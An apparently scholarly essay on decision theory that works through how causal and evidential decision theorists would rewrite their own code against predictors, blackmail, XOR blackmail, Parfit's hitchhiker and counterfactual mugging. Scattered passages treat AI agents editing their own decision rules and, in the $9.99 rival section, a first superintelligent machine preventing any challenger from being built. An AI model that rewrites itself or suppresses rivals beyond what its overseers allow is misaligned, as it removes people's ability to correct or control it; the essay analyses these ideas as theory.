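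Like the money pumps, these losses don't count against the possibility reading. The seller's offer threatens the survival of one version of CDT, in which an agent acts on the beliefs it has before taking its own choice into account. Such an agent is at risk where someone can predict it slightly better than chance and profit from doing so. An agent that follows equilibrium CDT is safe from the seller as long as she can't predict how its indecision will end. Judging by worst cases protects an agent from her even if she can predict that, but not from Gallow's swap.

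A CDT agent avoids these losses if nobody predicts well or if good predictors don't trade. A person might keep her choices hard enough to predict that she is safe most of the time. A program that others can copy and run is much more exposed, and its intelligence gives it little protection against someone who has a copy. But its intelligence does let it foresee these losses, which gives it a reason to change its decision rule before it meets the seller.

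## A causal decision theorist that can rewrite itself

A CDT agent judges changes to its own code by their effects, as it judges any other act. A change can affect predictors who later read the code, so an agent that expects to meet them can have a reason, by CDT's own standard, to stop using CDT.

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a CDT agent that is about to be copied and will then play a single prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the agent still uses CDT when the game starts, both players defect and get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate before it is copied, the copy inherits the new code and both get 2. CDT therefore recommends the rewrite, which is why Soares and Fallenstein call the theory "unstable under reflection."

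Suppose the agent misses this chance to rewrite itself and gets another after it has been copied. It can no longer affect the copy's code, so changing its own would lose it a point whatever the copy does. It leaves its code unchanged, the copy does the same, and each gets 1 point. The agent wants the same things as before, but it now treats the copy as a fixed part of the world. Before the copying, it would have given something up to prevent this shift.

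Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* describes the same conflict. Before a predictor arrives to set up Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent might pay an assistant $100 to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot the agent unless it leaves box A behind. After the prediction, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen this and left box B empty. Rewriting its own code works better than hiring the assistant, because the agent's later self would not want to undo the change.

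### A rewrite at 7 a.m.

An example on Arbital shows how the agent would rewrite itself. A CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. Later that morning it will face Newcomb's problem twice, with different predictors. One scanned its brain at 6 and the other will scan it at 8, but both will make their predictions at 9. Suppose each is right 99% of the time and the boxes hold the usual amounts. The first predictor can work out from the 6 a.m. scan how the agent will rewrite itself, so both predictors know equally well which decision rule it will use.

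The agent first considers the 8 a.m. scan, which will detect whatever rule it writes at 7 and so affect what goes into box B. A rule to take one box is worth $990,000 and a rule to take both is worth $11,000, so the agent writes the first rule.

Nothing the agent does at 7 a.m. can change the 6 a.m. scan or what the predictor will conclude from it. So, as in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The agent therefore tells its later self to take both boxes from this predictor, who foresees the instruction and usually leaves box B empty.

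| Rule | Expected from the 6 a.m. scanner | Expected from the 8 a.m. scanner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The successor installed at 7 a.m. | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT from the start | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The successor is much richer than an agent that kept CDT, but it expects $979,000 less than an FDT agent. The whole shortfall comes from the predictor who scanned at 6. Neither prediction existed at 7, but the successor still ignores any prediction based on information that the rewrite couldn't affect.

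The successor treats copies of itself in the same way. It cooperates with a selfish clone made after 7 but defects against one made before 7, even though that clone also rewrote itself at 7 and now runs an identical program. With the payoffs from the earlier twin case, these two would get $1,000 each, when they could have had $1,000,000 each by cooperating.

The agent needn't know in advance which problems it will meet, because it can install a general instruction. In the notation used earlier for CDT, it puts a whole rule *π* where the formula had a single act:

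$$\pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}(V \mid do(\mathrm{RULE}_{7\,\mathrm{a.m.}}=\pi))$$

The expectation uses the agent's beliefs at 7 a.m. Soares and Fallenstein describe the result as an agent that forever does what would have been best according to causal reasoning at the time of the change. Logical decision theorists call it Son-of-CDT. Unlike the original agent, it is reflectively stable: it has no reason to rewrite itself again, because it judges every later option from the standpoint of 7 a.m.

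If the agent had waited until 8:30, it could no longer have affected the second scan either, and its expected total would have fallen by $979,000. A CDT agent with enough foresight should therefore rewrite itself as soon as it can. Arbital quotes a saying among logical decision theorists that no sufficiently advanced AI would use CDT "for longer than 500 milliseconds".

Some predictions are based on facts that were fixed before the agent could rewrite itself. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, describe a predictor who reads the agent's DNA at birth. CDT then favours two-boxing at every point in the agent's life, so no rewrite would help.

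### Is there one Son-of-CDT?

Arbital summarizes the successor's rule as "LDT about correlations formed after 7am, CDT about correlations formed before 7am". The page presents this as what logical decision theorists generally think and doesn't give a proof.

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a CDT agent would do better to build a plain LDT successor than one that uses the mixed rule. If the agent wants paperclips, for example, the LDT successor would collect more money in problems that began before the handover, and could turn it into more paperclips. So if CDT picks whatever causes the most paperclips, it should pick LDT.

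But the CDT agent doesn't think its choice of successor causes those gains. It holds the old predictions fixed, so it expects an LDT successor to give up $1,000 every time. The commenter then acknowledged assuming, without saying so, that starting up a successor would make the predictor examine it and make a new prediction. If predictors always do this, the objection is correct, because no old predictions would still apply after the handover, and the mixed rule and LDT would do equally well.

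The summary on Arbital also needs a qualification about correlations formed after 7. The agent has a causal reason to make its successor take such a correlation into account only if the other party's behaviour depends on the rewrite, and the time is just a rough guide to whether it does. Suppose that at noon the successor and a stranger each read the same book about voting, and from then on they vote alike. The stranger would have read the book and voted the same way whatever the agent had written at 7, so the agent had no causal reason to install a rule that counts the stranger's vote along with the successor's. It would have had one if the stranger had learned to vote by watching the successor.

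Yudkowsky and Michael Cohen disagreed about this more broadly on Facebook in 2018. Yudkowsky said that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, as well defined as CDT itself, which CDT agents should arrive at "in a pretty convergent way". Cohen replied that it "could be literally anything", because what a CDT agent builds depends on which adversaries it expects.

Both are partly right. The formula above is definite once the agent's beliefs and causal model are specified, but the resulting program depends on them. If the agent expected someone to pay it a lot for using the alphabetical rule, it would install that rule. If it expected to meet only predictors that respond to what it does, not why, it would install something close to Arbital's description. Implementation costs could matter too. An agent that expects to meet just one predictor with an old scan expects to earn $1,000 less with LDT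 than with the mixed rule. If the mixed rule costs more than that to write and run, the agent should install LDT.

The result can also depend on the agent's beliefs about where it is. A predictor might make its forecast by simulating the agent forward from the 6 a.m. scan, and the simulated agent would reach its own 7 a.m. and consider rewriting itself. By Neal's argument about simulations, an agent that can't tell whether it is the simulated one has a causal reason to install one-boxing, even against old scans. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff if the agent's probability of being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001, provided that a simulated agent would care about the real one's money.

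Cooper and colleagues work out how far this idea extends. They model a predictor with 75% accuracy as one who tosses a coin, simulates the agent if it lands tails, and otherwise fills the box at random. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then assign a probability of a quarter or a third to being simulated, but both are far above the threshold. They also prove that if the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's policy, the agent can be given beliefs about its location under which CDT permits the policy that looked best in advance. CDT may also permit worse policies, and when predictions jump abruptly, sometimes no reasonable assignment of beliefs works. So two CDT agents who agree about every predictor could still install different successors because they disagree about whether they might be simulations.

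### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein reject the suggestion that a designer could leave a machine to improve its own decision theory. If CDT agents reliably turned themselves into FDT agents, it would hardly matter which rule the designer started with. Their main counterexample is a form of blackmail that works on a CDT agent and also on anything it would turn itself into.

An AI researcher has written a computer virus that would do $150 million of damage to a wealthy AI agent and the same to the researcher. The agent can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher is honest, predicts programs very well, and dislikes risk, so he releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million.

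In the simpler version of the story, a CDT agent can protect itself. If it gets the chance before the researcher obtains its code, it rewrites itself to refuse all such demands. The researcher reads the new code, sees that he wouldn't get any money, and doesn't release the virus.

In Retro Blackmail, the researcher already has the agent's original source code when the agent gets the chance to install a patch that would make it refuse. He hasn't yet decided whether to release the virus. The agent knows this, and knows that he will decide by working out what the original code does. It reasons that nothing it does now can affect that calculation.

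| | Researcher releases the virus | Researcher doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch and refuses | −$150 million | $0 |
| Agent leaves itself alone and pays | −$100 million | $0 |

If *q* is the agent's probability that the researcher will release the virus, the patch costs the agent $50 million × *q* on average and never benefits it. The agent therefore does not install it. The researcher has already predicted this from the original code, so he releases the virus and collects $100 million. An agent whose original code would have led it to install the patch would have lost nothing.

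Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent would even give up $49 million to avoid the patch if it were certain that the simulated version of itself would avoid it too. It would then lose $149 million in total, $1 million less than it expects to lose by refusing.

Rewriting itself earlier doesn't help the agent. Even if it can do so before the researcher steals anything, the code he later steals will be the original, and the agent regards what that code does as independent of what it decides now. The agent has had this weakness since it came into existence. Soares and Fallenstein add that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies in advance would resist the simpler blackmail but would still pay in this one.

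The agent does have ordinary causal defences. It could delete every copy of its original code before anyone steals one, and CDT would recommend paying to do so. It might also suspect that it is the researcher's simulation. Suppose the researcher runs the original code once, and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Even if it assumes that its counterpart won't install the patch, installing it has a 50% chance of saving $100 million and a 50% chance of costing $50 million, so CDT now recommends it. This defence is weaker if the researcher makes his prediction by proving a theorem about the code without running it, because the agent then has less reason to think that it might be inside his calculation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps it should identify with an accurate prediction anyway.

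The example is artificial in some ways, because it needs a blackmailer who is honest, predicts almost perfectly, and has the original code. The last condition is the least far-fetched for a program, because its developers will have the original code, and so will anyone who steals it.

### A rival who demands $9.99

Cohen began the 2018 discussion by saying he was more than 99% confident that things would go well if people built a superintelligent CDT agent that shared their goals. He knew it would soon stop being a CDT agent, but he trusted whatever it chose to become. Yudkowsky replied that an LDT agent could take nearly everything from it in bargaining.

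His example was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other either accepts or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. A CDT responder accepts a single cent, because a cent is better than nothing. A CDT proposer offers $9.99 if it knows that an LDT opponent will refuse anything less. The LDT agent therefore gets $9.99 in either role. Arbital gives the same result in whole dollars, with the LDT agent taking $9, assuming each player knows the other's code. Two LDT agents facing each other would have a harder problem, since each might try to commit first.

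Cohen asked why a CDT agent that could modify itself freely, in a world with no other advanced AI yet, wouldn't replace itself with something unexploitable before a rival appeared. Yudkowsky answered that the rival, an LDT agent, would ignore the attempt. It would predict what kind of descendant the CDT agent would build and set its demands accordingly. The CDT agent sees no causal path from its choice of descendant to those demands, so it treats them as fixed. A descendant that accepts a cent then does one cent better than one that refuses and gets nothing, so the CDT agent builds the one that accepts. The reasoning is the same as in Retro Blackmail. If Yudkowsky is right, every later generation inherits this vulnerability, because no descendant sees any reason to remove it.

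The argument depends on what the LDT agent responds to. If it bases its demands on the descendant's current code, a CDT agent will build a stubborn descendant, because doing so causes better offers. For example, a descendant whose code visibly rejects anything under $5 would get $5. So Yudkowsky's LDT agent has to base its demands on the descendant's ancestry, and has to stick to them even against a descendant that won't give in, in which case both get nothing.

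Cohen objected that it is unclear which agents count as a CDT agent's offspring, because almost anything a CDT agent does changes which agents will exist later. Some people have presumably reasoned by CDT, and every AI will come after them. If having a CDT ancestor is enough to be offered a cent, then an LDT agent built by a person with such an ancestor would be offered a cent too. Yudkowsky's reply, that Son-of-CDT is a definite algorithm, only partly answers this. An LDT agent would then know which program to look for, but a CDT agent that expects the search has a reason to build a different one. Cohen responded similarly that if the LDT agent would treat some kinds of newcomer fairly, a CDT agent would build that kind.

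Linda Linsefors asked how the LDT agent would learn the successor's history. She argued that, with the right modifications, the successor could pretend to be an agent that had always followed LDT, or leave the LDT agent unsure where it came from, and would then be safe. This seems correct if the LDT agent knows only what it has observed since the rewrite. The argument fails if the LDT agent has the original code or can reconstruct the successor's origins from other records, which a very capable agent might be able to do.

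Cohen's other reply was that if the first superintelligent machine is a CDT agent, it can prevent anything able to challenge it from being built, so it will have no rivals to exploit it. He added that this holds even for a more limited machine, because people would only count the outcome as a success if the machine could prevent such challengers, and once it can, a better decision theory adds nothing. The dominant AI in the scenarios of Miller and colleagues is in the same position and can keep whatever goals it likes. The successor's safety then depends on having no rivals, because its decision rule is still just as easy to exploit if one does appear.

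Yudkowsky accepted that people could probably use a CDT agent for a limited task, if it thought only about a narrow range of nearby things, was not superintelligent in every domain, and was not free to modify itself. Such an agent might well keep CDT, but only because its designers had restricted its intelligence and its access to its own code. It is therefore poor evidence that CDT and high intelligence are a stable combination.

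### From self-replacement to irrationality

Logical decision theorists see a causal decision theorist's wish to rewrite itself as evidence that CDT is the wrong account of rational choice. They argue on Arbital that their own theory covers both how a rational agent chooses now and how it wants to choose later, whereas a causal decision theorist needs a second theory to describe the complicated, supposedly irrational algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self.

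James Joyce's reply to the charge that CDT agents end up poor also applies to this argument. He imagines Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000 in a Newcomb problem and admits that she would like to be more like Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Joyce says that Rachel is wishing for Irene's options and isn't endorsing Irene's choice. Likewise, a CDT agent can rewrite its rule before a scan to get a full box and still consistently believe that leaving $1,000 behind is a mistake it has arranged to make. In moral philosophy, a utilitarian may similarly conclude that people do more good by following simple rules than by calculating consequences, without concluding that utilitarianism is false.

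Joe Carlsmith, who rejects CDT for other reasons, points out that with the right rewards it can be rational to turn oneself into almost anything. If a superintelligent being paid millions to anyone who believed that Paris is in Ohio, an agent might sensibly acquire that belief, but Paris would still be in France. An agent's willingness to adopt or drop a rule therefore doesn't show whether the rule is correct. The same applies to FDT, since FDT agents would abandon it if a predictor gave a fortune to every agent that did so.

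Carlsmith suggests repairing the argument by considering only changes that help across many situations, or only cases that we regard as fair. Newcomb's predictor does seem fairer than the one who rewards false beliefs about Paris, since she responds only to what the agent will choose. But the two sides disagree about fairness much as they disagree about choice. According to Arbital, each decision theory has its own class of fair problems. Under CDT, a problem is fair if the results depend only on the physical act, and CDT agents do as well as anyone in those problems. Under FDT, problems where the results depend on how the agent is disposed to act are also fair. A causal decision theorist can therefore reject the appeal to fairness by denying that Newcomb's problem is fair. The appeal to many situations is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how often an agent meets predictors, which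 is a question of fact.

Stability doesn't prove that a decision theory is right either. Arbital notes that an agent following the alphabetical rule would choose to keep it, since "alphabetical decision theory" comes before "causal" and "logical" in the alphabet. Besides pointing to stability, logical decision theorists therefore argue that LDT agents end up richer across a wider range of problems and don't need to believe anything false.

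The stability reading depends on whether the agent would rewrite itself, regardless of who wins this argument. A CDT agent will do so if it expects predictors to read its new code and can change the code easily. It will keep CDT if it expects no predictors, or if it expects them all to work from an old copy of its code. A more intelligent agent is less likely to keep CDT here, because it is more likely to foresee the predictors and find a way to rewrite itself.

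None of this shows that intelligent agents converge on FDT, because CDT agents replace CDT with a rule that depends on when they make the change. Suppose one CDT agent rewrites itself at 7 a.m. and another at noon, and a predictor scans both at 10 a.m. For as long as they exist, the first will take one box from this predictor and the second will take two. Each could study the other's rule and FDT, and understand exactly how much richer an FDT agent would be, but neither would have a reason to switch by its own standards.

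## An evidential decision theorist that can see its future choices

EDT avoids most of the losses that give a CDT agent a reason to rewrite itself. An EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, cooperates with its twin and buys nothing from the seller with two boxes. It also does better when a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in the city where Death has already foreseen he will be. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. An EDT agent expects to die in either city, so it stays and saves the money. A CDT agent keeps changing its mind about which city to choose, as it did about the seller's boxes.

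*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) presents counterexamples to EDT as well as to causal decision theory. The most troublesome one for EDT involves a letter about termites.

### XOR Blackmail

A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 if she received a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if either the house has termites or the homeowner will pay, but not both. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. The problem is usually called XOR blackmail, after "exclusive or", the logical term for this kind of condition.

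Suppose 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is never wrong.

| Homeowner | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays if she gets the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuses if she gets the letter | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses $0 | $10,000 |

A policy of paying costs $990 on average and doesn't prevent termites, since 1% of houses have them either way. It only changes which homeowners get letters.

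An EDT agent that has just opened the letter pays. If it pays, the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000. If it refuses, the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000. A CDT agent refuses because paying has no effect on termites. An FDT agent refuses because a different decision would change whether the letter came, but not whether the house had termites.

If the EDT agent thinks about such letters before one arrives, it agrees with the other two. Deciding on Monday to refuse any letter that comes on Tuesday isn't evidence about termites, so the agent compares the two average losses. It would pay up to $990 to bind itself to refuse.

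A defender of EDT can point out that everyone who receives the letter either pays and has a sound house or refuses and has an infested one. Among recipients, the payers are therefore richer, and they could cite their wealth in their defense, as one-boxers often do. But this comparison leaves out all the refusers who have no termites and so never got a letter. Any comparison of which agents will have money later has to include them.

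Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma* describes how a greedy predictor could exploit this. She checks which EDT agents in town have no termites, writes to all of them, and collects $1,000 from each. She can't do this to CDT or FDT agents, who get a letter only if they do have termites and so receive a free warning.

She doesn't need to be infallible either. If she predicts correctly 99% of the time, the chance of termites given the letter is 50% for an agent that refuses and about 0.01% for one that pays. Even at 52% accuracy, the chances are about 1.08% and 0.92%. That difference is worth about $1,600 to the agent, so it still pays.

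The original version, which Soares and Fallenstein call Evidential Blackmail, has higher stakes. An AI agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and a researcher who has its source code sends a similar letter asking for $100 million. An agent that would pay expects to lose $100.2 million in total, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

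### Paying to change the news

Honest, greedy predictors who investigate termites might be rare, so *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) offers a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light in his cell flashes red or green. The light matches the coin 90% of the time, with red for tails and green for heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to make the light red in any later round, whatever the coin showed. He loses his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

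John now sees red. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he is someone who pays, he may be in the second round. In that case, if he also saw red in the first round, he rigged the light, so the second flash gives him no new evidence and tails is still 90% likely. If he saw green first, the two flashes cancel out and tails is 50% likely. Paying therefore puts his confidence between 50% and 90%, or at about 87% if he treats every red flash he might be seeing as equally likely. EDT recommends paying for this slightly better news, although the coin has already landed and paying only makes his evidence less reliable.

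The argument depends on how people should reason when they don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that it fails if information about one's own place in time shouldn't change one's beliefs about the coin. They also say that requiring acts to be ratifiable would plausibly change EDT's verdict, though they are sceptical of that requirement because it sometimes forbids every option.

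They contrast this with a case where an EDT agent pays not to learn something. In Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent gives them $1. The agent knows that if it sees the contents, it will take both boxes whatever they are, and that the predictor has probably foreseen this. So it pays the $1, takes only the opaque box and probably gets the million. Unlike John, it benefits from paying, because not knowing the contents changes what it will do later.

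An EDT agent that pays to avoid information could still be highly intelligent. It avoids only information that would make it act in a way it now disapproves of, and few facts about physics or engineering are like that, so its research could go on as before.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

EDT succeeds in Newcomb's problem only if the agent doesn't know what is in the box. In a problem based on one of Parfit's, the agent knows too much for EDT to succeed. The agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give her the money. She can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

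Once in the city, a CDT agent sees that paying won't cause anything good, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps the money. It already knows that it was rescued, so paying would no longer be evidence of a rescue, only of being $1,000 poorer. Both agents are intelligent enough to foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

An agent that will pay has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, for an average loss of $10,990. An agent that won't pay has a 99% chance of dying, for an average loss of $990,000. Both the EDT agent and the CDT agent would therefore give up as much as $979,010 in the desert to bind themselves to pay. The CDT agent would do so because binding itself causes the driver to believe its promise.

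An agent can bind itself without rewriting its code. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem* considers an agent that puts $1,001 in escrow and gets it back only if it later leaves $1,000 behind. The same deposit would bind the hitchhiker, who would then lose a dollar more by cheating the driver than by paying her. But the agent has to understand the whole situation, and be able to commit itself, before it learns the crucial fact. A hitchhiker that can't edit its own code or reach a bank will probably die, even if it understands the problem perfectly.

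Foresight puts this hitchhiker at a disadvantage. A less self-aware agent might sincerely believe that it would pay, convince the driver, and then change its mind in the city. A more intelligent agent can't do this because it foresees that it won't pay. But if it can rewrite itself, the same foresight gives it a reason to become an agent that will pay before the driver asks.

The EDT agent pays the predictor and refuses to pay the driver, and in both cases it wishes it had bound itself to do the opposite. Each time, an observation changes what the agent's act is evidence for, and so changes its choice. One response to such reversals is an updateless theory, under which the agent chooses a policy before observing anything.

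### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion is an older objection to EDT, and self-knowledge does more to answer it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion have a 99% chance of fatal cancer and others have a 1% chance. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. If the agent treats smoking as a sure sign of the lesion, EDT values smoking at $11,000 and refraining at $990,000. The figures are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the lesion in place of the prediction.

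Because the numbers match, many philosophers concluded that an agent must either smoke and take two boxes or not smoke and take one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a CDT agent treats the two cases differently when it can plan ahead. It would bind itself to one-boxing before the prediction, but would turn down an offer to bind itself never to smoke, because that wouldn't make cancer less likely.

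Ellery Eells defended EDT in another way. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to, and an agent can notice that it wants to smoke. This craving, or "tickle", is already the bad news. Among people with the same craving, those who smoke are no more likely to have the lesion than those who don't:

$$P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{craving},\,\text{smoke}) = P(\text{lesion} \mid \text{craving},\,\text{refrain})$$

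The risk of cancer is then the same whether or not the agent smokes. Smoking is worth $1,000 more, so a self-aware EDT agent smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares are sympathetic to this reply, though they reject EDT. They note that if everyone were an ordinary EDT agent, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation for the agent to worry about. The objection works only if the agent lives among people who decide differently from it, doesn't know that they do, and doesn't know its own desires. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

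*Smoking Lesion Steelman* tries to repair the smoking lesion problem with a variant that CDT handles correctly but even an updateless form of EDT gets wrong. In this variant, the agent acts on preferences that it can't observe. Such machines are possible, but better self-knowledge would remove this defect, so the variant is weak evidence against combining EDT with very high intelligence.

### Does self-knowledge bring EDT and CDT together?

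The tickle defence also works in some versions of Newcomb's problem, where it costs the agent money. Suppose the predictor relies on a personality test and the agent has seen its own results. The agent then knows what the predictor probably predicted, so its choice adds little or no evidence about what is in box B. It takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would. If the test tends to identify people who reason like this, the predictor will usually have left box B empty. An EDT agent with less insight into itself would take only box B and probably get the million.

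So against a predictor who uses rough information that the agent also has, better self-knowledge makes EDT behave more like CDT. Whether it does so in general is disputed. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) reports that critics have argued that neither tickles nor ratification reconciles the theories, but that Simon Huttegger has since developed an account of deliberation that brings their recommendations together.

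The exact twin shows why knowing one's desires may not be enough. The agent might know all its beliefs and desires, and know that its twin shares them, but it doesn't yet know what it will conclude from them. It can only find out by finishing its deliberation, and by then it has decided. Since the twin will reach the same conclusion, cooperating is still evidence, while the agent deliberates, that the twin will cooperate. A standard EDT agent therefore cooperates and a CDT agent defects, however well each understands itself.

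The same distinction applies to XOR Blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares, who assume an infallible predictor, say that an EDT agent with perfect self-knowledge still pays, even if it already knows that it will, so ratification doesn't help either. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) likewise finds that these defences fail where the correlation is perfect. If the predictor instead relied on a personality test that the agent had seen, the agent would know roughly what the predictor had predicted. If the test marked the agent as a payer, the letter would be good news whatever the agent did next, so it could keep its $1,000. If the test marked the agent as a refuser, the letter would mean that it probably had termites, and paying wouldn't change this. The agent would refuse in both cases, like a CDT agent.

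Self-knowledge can also lead an EDT agent to make the worse choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a choice between $1 and $100, with a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If that happens, the agent needs a $1,000 check-up. An EDT agent that expects to take the $1 regards taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has hit it, which would mean a net loss of $900. So it takes the $1. An agent that expects to take the $100 reasons the same way about the $1 and takes the $100. Both have accurate beliefs about themselves, so better forecasting wouldn't lead the first one to take the $100.

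How similar the two theories are in practice therefore depends on who is predicting the agent's choices. An introspective EDT agent will often act like a CDT agent towards people who judge it by its habits or reputation, but like an ordinary EDT agent towards someone who can run its program or towards a copy of itself that faces the same choice.

### What an EDT agent would rewrite itself into

An EDT agent that foresees problems like XOR blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker has a reason to change its decision rule before it faces them. It doesn't adopt Son-of-CDT, the rule a CDT agent would install, because it judges each possible successor by the outcomes that choosing it would be evidence for.

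The difference shows up in the earlier example where an agent can rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and faces predictors who scan it at 6 and at 8. A CDT agent installs one-boxing only for the later scan. An EDT agent that hasn't learned what the 6 a.m. scan revealed treats its choice at 7 as evidence about both scans, so it installs one-boxing for both and expects $1,980,000, as much as an FDT agent. It would also install the patch that a CDT agent rejects in Retro Blackmail, because installing it is evidence that the researcher has foreseen a refusal and won't release the virus.

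But an EDT agent can't get the same benefit from facts it has already learned. If it gains the power to rewrite itself after receiving the termite letter, it will arrange to refuse later letters but still pay this one.

| Situation at the time of the rewrite | Son-of-CDT | Successor of an EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Old scan, result unknown | takes two boxes | takes one box |
| Termite letter already open | refuses | pays |
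| Termite letters still to come | refuses | refuses |
| Already rescued by the driver | keeps the money | keeps the money |
| Rides still to come | pays | pays |

In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden works out how the successor would treat other agents when nobody can predict or observe anyone else's choices. Alice and Bob each choose a successor, and the successors then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other $10. Alice can install either a program that always keeps its dollar or an updateless EDT program that would cooperate. She thinks Bob has a 50% chance of installing the updateless program, and that her choice is no evidence about his choice or about what his successor will do.

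If Alice installs the cooperative program, she expects to gain $4, which is $5 (half of $10) minus the $1 the program sends. If she installs the selfish one, she expects $5. So she installs the selfish one, even though the two updateless programs would almost certainly have acted alike. Finnveden concludes that an EDT agent wants its successor to help those the agent itself was correlated with when it made the change, regardless of the successor's own correlations.

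This makes the successor different from the most natural form of updateless EDT. A commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent should make itself updateless if it expects its future self to act against its present preferences but wants to leave the details to that self, which will have more computing power. Finnveden's argument supports handing over the details, but not every kind of updatelessness. The successor would keep investigating which agents its parent had been correlated with, and would change which ones it helped as it learned more.

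An EDT agent's successor differs most sharply from Son-of-CDT when copies of the agent are too far apart for any signal to pass between them. Suppose two such copies rewrite themselves at the same moment, and their successors then face the twin's choice described earlier. A CDT agent knows that its rewrite can't affect the other copy, so it installs defection, and each gets $1,000. For an EDT agent, installing cooperation is evidence that the other copy is installing it too, so it installs cooperation, and each gets $1,000,000.

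Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends this idea to distant strangers with different goals. He starts from a game in which each of 20 similar people can either give everyone else $2 or take $5. Each gets $5 if they all take and $38 if they all give. He argues that a large enough universe probably contains many agents who reason as we do about such choices, so if we help with their goals, they are more likely to help with ours. An EDT agent that accepted this would want its successor to keep helping them. A CDT agent that cared only about its own goals would expect helping them to cause no benefit in return, so it would not build its successor to do so.

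An EDT successor may help people other than those who can repay it. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol, who can each pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Alice thinks her choice makes Bob 50 percentage points more likely to choose as she does, Bob thinks the same about Carol, and Carol about Alice. If Alice helps Bob, this is evidence that Bob will help Carol, which doesn't benefit Alice. If Alice instead helps Carol, who thinks she can influence Alice, this is evidence that Bob will help Alice, and Alice expects a net gain of $0.50. Finnveden warns that such results may need many more qualifications once agents can predict each other. In Alice and Bob's game, for example, the cooperative program would have been a much better choice if each could have seen what the other installed.

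## Agents that choose a policy instead of an act

CDT and EDT agents sometimes want to bind their later selves. Logical decision theorists designed FDT and UDT to remove that wish, since an agent that already does whatever it would have bound itself to do gains nothing by binding itself. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents don't need precommitments because they "can simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". Acting this way looks attractive in Parfit's hitchhiker, where the agent survives because it pays, but stranger in cases where paying brings the agent no benefit in the world it actually lives in.

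### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a case of this kind. Omega, an honest and extremely accurate predictor, has tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and Omega now asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it had predicted that the agent would pay the $100 on tails.

Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After the toss, paying just costs $100. Nesov rules out the usual ways to justify paying. The agent hears about the game only after the coin has landed, so it couldn't have signed a contract that fined it for refusing. It will never meet Omega again. The coin is deterministic, so no copy of the agent in another branch of the universe is collecting the $10,000.

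According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both refuse, just as they keep the driver's money once she has brought them to the city. UDT pays. It chooses the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\sum_{w}P_0(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

where $P_0$ is the agent's prior (its probabilities before it observed anything), each *w* is a way the world might be, and *U(w, π)* is the value of what happens in that world if the agent follows policy *π*. The UDT agent knows that the coin landed tails. It uses this fact to look up what its policy says to do on tails, but it doesn't change the weights it used to choose the policy.

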